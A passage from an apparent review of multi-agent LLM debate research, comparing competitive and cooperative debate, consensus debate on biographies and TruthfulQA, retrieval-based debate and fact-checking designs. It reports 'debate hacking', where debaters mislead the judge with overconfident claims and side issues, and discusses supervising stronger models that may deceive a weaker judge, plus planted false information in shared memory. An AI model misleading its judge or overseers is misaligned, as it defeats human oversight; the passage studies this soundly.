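|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 86 | 44 | 67.9 |
| Both, competitive, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 57 | 27 | 59.3 |
| Both, competitive, Llama as judge | 85 | 45 | 66.4 |
| Both, ColMAD, either judge | 87 | 48 | 65.7 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 76 | 17 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 80.0 |
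| Both, competitive, QwQ as judge | 47 | 10 | 64.3 |
| Both, ColMAD, QwQ as judge | 82 | 17 | 84.3 |
| Flagging everything | 87 | 53 | 62.1 |

With GPT-4o-mini and Llama, ColMAD found every error, but only by flagging 135 of the 140 responses. It gave fewer right verdicts than either model alone. On the question-answering task, however, it raised the share of right verdicts to 63.6%, from 58.6% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

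The results for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are better evidence for ColMAD. Both are reasoning models, and neither flags everything. When they cooperated, they found six more errors than QwQ alone, with the same number of false alarms. This is a real improvement in judgment, though it comes from only one run. When the same two models competed, they found far fewer errors than either did alone.

### Why competition lost errors

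Chen and colleagues blame "debate hacking", in which debaters mislead the judge to win. They describe debaters that misread the task's requirements, made overconfident claims or steered the argument towards side issues. In one debate, an agent argued that a problem didn't need to include the cost of a scooter and called the opposing case "fundamentally flawed".

Another cause seems to be that the debate dropped errors both models had already found. On their own, GPT-4o-mini missed only two of the 87 errors and Llama only one, so both found at least 84 of the same errors. After the two models competed, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, only 57 of the detected errors remained, so the debate lost at least 27 of these. For the two reasoning models, the same calculation gives at least 16.

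This could happen only if the models debated responses on which they already agreed, with one of them assigned to argue that there was no error. ColMAD's published algorithm skips the debate when the models agree. Some of competition's losses therefore came from debates in which one model had to defend a verdict that neither believed. A fairer test would use the same rule for both methods to decide when to debate.

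The choice of judge also greatly affected competition's results. Averaged over the three tasks, its F2 score was 57.3 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 80.2 with Llama, although the debaters were the same two models. ColMAD scored 86.3 with either judge. Without its instructions to quote evidence, admit weaknesses and state confidence, ColMAD scored 85.6 with Llama as judge, about 5 points more than competition with the same judge. The paper reports a large lead for this version because it compares the 85.6 with competition's 57.3 under GPT-4o-mini, without accounting for the different judges.

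Still, the extra instructions hardly matter in this comparison, since removing all three lowered ColMAD's score by less than a point. The comparison also counts against the theory as an explanation. Competition did a lot of harm in practice, because real judges can't tell when to ignore a debate. With a perfect judge it could never do harm, since the judge could ignore a misleading debate and do as well as it would have with the first answers.

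A debate can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the debates identified the same mistakes as human annotators. In debates between Llama and DeepSeek-R1, ColMAD identified 44.1% of the mistakes about which numbers had to be integers, while competitive debate and DeepSeek-R1 alone each identified 38.2%. ColMAD did at least as well as DeepSeek-R1 alone in all five categories of mistake, but several categories seem to contain only a few cases.

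### Trained debaters and weaker judges

Chen and colleagues only told existing models to win, instead of training them through competition as in the 2018 proposal. That instruction may make a model more aggressive without making it better at spotting false arguments. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, competition helped only when the critic was learning.

The main experiment also doesn't test whether debate lets a weaker judge supervise stronger models, because the judge was always a copy of one of the debaters. That could bias its verdicts. Liang and colleagues found that a GPT-4 judge chose the GPT-4 debater over the GPT-3.5 debater in 136 of 200 debates, and in 120 when the two swapped roles. They took this as a sign that a judge favors its own model. But GPT-4 was also the better translator, which may be why it won more often.

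Chen and colleagues did run one small test with a weaker judge, in which Mistral 7B judged debates between two copies of GPT-4o-mini:

| | Average F2 |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B alone | 65.3 |
| Mistral 7B judging a competitive debate | 53.2 |
| Mistral 7B judging ColMAD | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 82.2 |

Cooperation helped the weak judge and competition hurt it, the opposite of what supporters of competition would expect. However, the judge would have done even better by accepting GPT-4o-mini's own verdict. That is reasonable if the stronger model is honest, and nothing in this experiment gave it a reason to be dishonest, but competition is meant for cases where the judge can't assume honesty.

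### Do competing debaters learn more slowly?

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied competition during training, though only in theory. They proved that competing debaters can make far more mistakes than cooperating ones.

In their model, yes-or-no questions arrive one at a time. A proposer answers each question, exchanges arguments with a responder, and receives a verdict from a judge. The debaters never see the true answers. They also don't know which rule the judge uses, only a set of possible rules. Under each of these rules, the right answer has an argument that no reply can defeat. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the proposer gives. Competing debaters each try to get the verdict they want, while cooperating debaters choose their answers and arguments together to make as few mistakes as possible.

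The proof uses an example with one special question and many ordinary ones. The verdict on the special question is correct whatever the debaters argue. The correct answer to every ordinary question is no, but the proposer can defend it only by guessing a hidden bit (a 0 or a 1) that varies by question. If it guesses wrong, the responder can win.

Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They answer no to every ordinary question, and if they get the special question wrong, they learn the answer from the verdict.

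The theory evaluates a competing proposer by how many debates it loses in the worst case. The worst case is when every question is a new ordinary one, because the proposer then loses half the debates however well it plays. A proposer that also answers the special question at random every time, never learning from the verdicts, loses half of those debates too. Its worst case is no worse, so it counts as optimal. But if the special question comes up in every round, this proposer will answer it wrong half the time forever.

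The theorem shows that two debaters can play optimally, by this definition, and still learn nothing. It doesn't show that competition has to slow learning down. A competing proposer could repeat the last verdict on the special question, and that strategy would have the same worst case and lead to at most one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues also found that cooperation gives little protection against an unreliable judge. In another example, the right answer is the same for every question, and the verdict matches it for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Cooperating debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. But if the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, whatever the arguments, the verdicts are right only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time, so the debaters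 learn nothing from them and can only guess. In standard online learning, where the learner sees a label after each answer, corrupting a third of the labels would allow an error rate close to a third instead of a half.

Like ColMAD, the cooperative version of this model assumes that both debaters want to find the truth. Irving and colleagues chose competition because they needed a way to reward honesty, and a proof that honest partners learn faster doesn't provide one.

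### Was cooperation the mistake?

Restoring competition to consensus debate made prompted models do worse, by about 20 points in the most careful comparison available. It should have helped if consensus debate disappoints because it dropped competition. The unequal rules and weak judges explain part of the gap, but these experiments show no sign that trying to win makes a model better at finding errors.

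Pressure to agree is a more plausible cause of missed errors than cooperation itself. The moderate disagreement that worked best for Liang and colleagues and the instructions in ColMAD both let agents keep an objection without requiring them to defend one side no matter what. But the evidence for this is modest too, since consensus debate scored only 1.4 points below ColMAD.

The argument for competition is stronger when a judge supervises models that know more than it does and may have reasons to mislead it. Testing this argument would require training competing and cooperating debaters with the same weaker judge, and including some debaters that gain from deceiving it.

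## Factual answers that cannot be put to a vote

Two accurate biographies of the same person can cover different events in different words, so there is no most common biography for a vote to pick. Debate might therefore be more useful here than on tests with a single answer, where voting is an alternative.

### The original factual tests

Du and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo write bullet-point biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists. Models of the time often got institutions and dates wrong in this task. They also used 100 MMLU questions and a chess test that only required the model to name a legal move.

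| Method | Biographies (%) | MMLU (%) | Legal chess moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 29.3 ± 2.6 |
| One answer, then self-criticism | 68.3 ± 2.9 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 38.8 ± 2.9 |
| Debate among three agents | 73.8 ± 2.3 | 71.1 ± 4.6 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

If the margins are standard errors, debate's lead over a single answer is about four standard errors on chess moves and two and a half on biographies, but only about one on MMLU.

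The paper reports no voting score for any of the three tests, on the grounds that individual responses are hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but votes can be counted for MMLU answers, which are single letters, and for chess moves. Ferreira and colleagues later compared voting with debate on MMLU, using 23 small open models. A single answer was right 69.9% of the time, a debate 76.5% and a vote among nine answers 76.8%. Voting would probably also have produced most of the MMLU gain in the original paper.

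The biography scores have a different problem, which is that they miss many invented facts. For each person, Du and colleagues took a list of true facts from Wikipedia and asked ChatGPT whether the biography was consistent with each one. ChatGPT could answer yes, no or uncertain, and the score ignored the uncertain cases. If a biography mentions an award that the person never won, and nothing on the list contradicts it, the award doesn't affect the score. Du and colleagues acknowledge this. Using the same kind of model as writer and judge is a minor weakness by comparison, since the judge was given the true fact and only had to compare it with the biography.

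Leaving a fact out of a biography probably doesn't lower the score much, because ChatGPT should answer "uncertain" for that fact. A debate that removed both true and false claims could therefore still raise the score.

### Facts that drop out

Debate is supposed to help by removing claims that the agents disagree about. Copies of a model tend to give different answers when the model is unsure of a fact. Du and colleagues found that agents that noticed these disagreements often left the fact out or agreed on one version that was more accurate on average, though not always right. They compare this to consulting several sources for a biography and trusting the facts that all of them give.

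The comparison works only if the sources are independent. Suppose three copies of a model write about a computer scientist who was born in 1938, took a doctorate at Cornell, wrote a textbook on compilers and never won the Turing Award:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1938 | 1938 | 1938 | 1938 |
| Doctorate | MIT | Stanford | Berkeley | Left out |
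| Turing Award | Won | Won | Won | Won |
| Textbook | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out |

The debate removes three false claims about the doctorate, but also the true claim about the textbook. The share of true claims rises from 40% to 50%. The false award survives because all three copies of the model state it, and it now looks as well supported as the year of birth. Using different models would help only partly, since they also share many errors.

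Du and colleagues also noticed that agents were very hard to persuade about a fact when many copies gave the same answer. They suggested using "ease of persuasion" to measure a model's actual confidence, because agents always said they were highly confident when asked. But this measures only confidence, and the copies in the example would defend the award as firmly as the year of birth.

### Agreement without discussion

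The biography in the last column doesn't require a debate. A program could split each draft into separate claims and keep those that appear in at least two drafts. This would also miss shared errors, but the drafts stay independent, so one copy's mistake can't spread to another.

Ferreira and colleagues came closest to rerunning the biography test. They had their 23 models write about 40 computer scientists. Three other models judged whether a reference article supported each claim, contradicted it or didn't settle it. The score is the share of claims that were supported, leaving out those the article didn't settle.

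- A single biography scored 54.6%.
- The final biographies from a three-agent debate scored 55.6%.
- Nine biographies written independently scored 64.6%.

Debate's one-point gain over a single biography came entirely from one model, Ministral 3 8B, whose score rose from 31.4% to 55.9%. The other 22 models showed no change on average.

The 64.6% covers all the claims in the nine drafts pooled together, not a single improved biography made from them. Pooling doesn't select the more accurate claims, so it shouldn't by itself make the text more accurate than a typical draft. Ferreira and colleagues attribute part of the ten-point gap to eight models whose single biographies were unrepresentative. They consider the comparison with debate more robust, since the debate score also pools several biographies per person. Independent drafts scored higher than debate for 21 of the 23 models, which suggests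 that reading each other's biographies made these small models less accurate. None of the conditions kept only the claims that the drafts shared, so the study doesn't show how well that would work.

According to the paper's totals, the scores also cover only 18% to 28% of the models' claims, depending on the judge, because the reference articles couldn't settle the rest. Models that write less can score higher. The smallest model in one family had the highest score for a single biography, 87.3%, partly because models in that family declined to write about unfamiliar people.

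Another approach is to choose one draft instead of comparing claims. Universal Self-Consistency (2023) gives a model all the drafts and has it pick one. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a version in which the model is instructed to pick the response most consistent with the majority. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) compares Universal Self-Consistency with a method that doesn't need a model to choose. This method converts each draft into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that drafts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups the drafts and returns the one closest to the center of the largest group.

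On news summaries, this central draft scored about one point higher than a random one on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The gain was up to 4 points on programming problems and up to 17 on mathematics. Asking a model to choose a draft also usually beat picking one at random, but the results often leveled off or got worse as the number of drafts grew. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method lost about two points on the programming test. Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty identifying agreement among many long texts.

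Both methods return a draft unchanged, including any errors. A debate can rewrite the text, so in principle it could do better. Choi and colleagues tested this on summaries from the same collection of news articles, using copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The best single agent scored 27.6 on ROUGE-1. In the debate, the best agent scored 26.9 after one round, 27.7 after two and 28.3 after three. On ROUGE-L, which measures matching word sequences, the debate never beat the single agent's 18.7.

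These changes are small, and picking the best agent in each round requires the reference summary. The test also didn't compare debate with any method based on agreement. Neither this test nor the work of Ontalvilla and colleagues shows much about factual accuracy, because a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still contain a wrong name or number.

### Facts that argument can't settle

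An agent can find a mistake in another's arithmetic by redoing the calculation, but it can't find a wrong date that way. Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, found this problem in debates on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. One question asked for the exact words the Queen says to her mirror in the 1937 film of *Snow White*. The agents couldn't work out the quotation by reasoning, and they didn't address each other's points.

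Debate raised scores on the test as a whole when four different models, with 3 to 675 billion parameters, criticized each other's answers and revised their own over four rounds. The models' scores also moved closer together. Scores hardly changed when each model revised alone. Teams of four copies of one model gained nothing, whether the model was small, medium or large. This is what we would expect from the biography example.

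But the mixed team's gain is hard to interpret without a vote among the same models, which Pecher didn't include. Some of it may come from weaker models adopting the answers of stronger ones. On the ten questions Pecher examined by hand, the largest model gave fewer right answers after each round of debate than when it revised alone. Estornell and Liu's mixed teams had lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, so the benefit seems to depend on the models or the instructions. Pecher told the critics to point out errors, which isn't part of standard consensus debate.

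### Bringing in documents

Retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, gives agents something to check a fact against. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), each agent reads a different document and answers from it alone. Another agent merges the answers and explains the result, and the first agents can then revise their answers. Each agent learns from this summary about documents it hasn't read, so the discussion gives it new information even if every agent runs on the same model.

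*Tool-MAD* (2026) has agents search again in every round. Each agent uses the other's last answer to write its next query, so an objection can lead to new evidence. If they still disagree after the final round, a judge decides with the help of scores that measure how closely each agent kept to its evidence.

Access to documents seems to matter much more than the design of the team. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compared debates with and without document retrieval on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two tests that require combining facts from several articles. Retrieval cut the share of wrong final answers from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

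This shows that retrieval helps in a debate, but a single model with the same documents might do as well. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which a single call matched or beat five multi-agent designs on questions of this kind when all had the same limit on reasoning tokens. The multi-agent designs caught up only when the supplied text was heavily corrupted.

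Agents can also fail to use what they find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that in failed debates, agents that had agreed too early later ignored the result of a search or another tool 2.8 times as often as in comparable debates. Such early agreement appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, while errors in handling evidence were about equally common in both.

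The paper emphasizes that wrong majorities usually stayed wrong. But right majorities were even more stable, so its figures are still fairly favorable to debate on these two tests. From the start of the debate to the end, the share of questions on which the majority was right rose from about 41% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 21% to 36% on MuSiQue. These figures don't separate the effect of discussion from that of retrieved documents or a second try.

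Documents can contradict each other too, so designers have to decide how much of the conflict to show the agents. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared a shared memory that returns one winning fact with one that returns all the conflicting versions in ranked order. Showing the conflict raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by 0.34 at equal cost, and reduced successful attacks from 22 to 7 among 122 items that contained planted false information.

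### Voting on one claim at a time

*MAD-Fact* (2025) checks long answers, which can't be put to a vote as a whole. One agent splits an answer into single claims that can be checked, and several agents with different roles then look up evidence and debate each claim. Since each claim ends with a verdict, agents could instead judge it independently and vote, so debate has to be more accurate than that vote to be worth using.

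Pavlíček and colleagues made a similar comparison on 300 real claims. Every method received the same evidence, taken from professional fact-checking data and mixed with irrelevant passages. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information".

In their multi-agent method, the Tribunal, two agents quote evidence for or against a claim, and a program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows without knowing what the agent who chose it was trying to prove. The program works out the verdict from the quotations that pass, so the agents don't have to reach a consensus.

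| Method | Right verdicts (of 300) |
|---|---|
| One answer from a 9-billion-parameter model | 186 |
| One answer from a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family | 156 |
| Vote among five answers from the smaller model | 196 |
| The Tribunal alone, with various models | 153 to 164 |
| The smaller model, overruled wherever the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

The Tribunal did poorly alone because it reached no verdict on almost half of the claims. As a check on the smaller model, it added nine correct verdicts, while a vote using similar resources added ten. Both gains are only about three percentage points, so accuracy in this experiment is no reason to prefer the more complicated method. Unlike a vote, the Tribunal leaves a list of checked quotations that a person can read.
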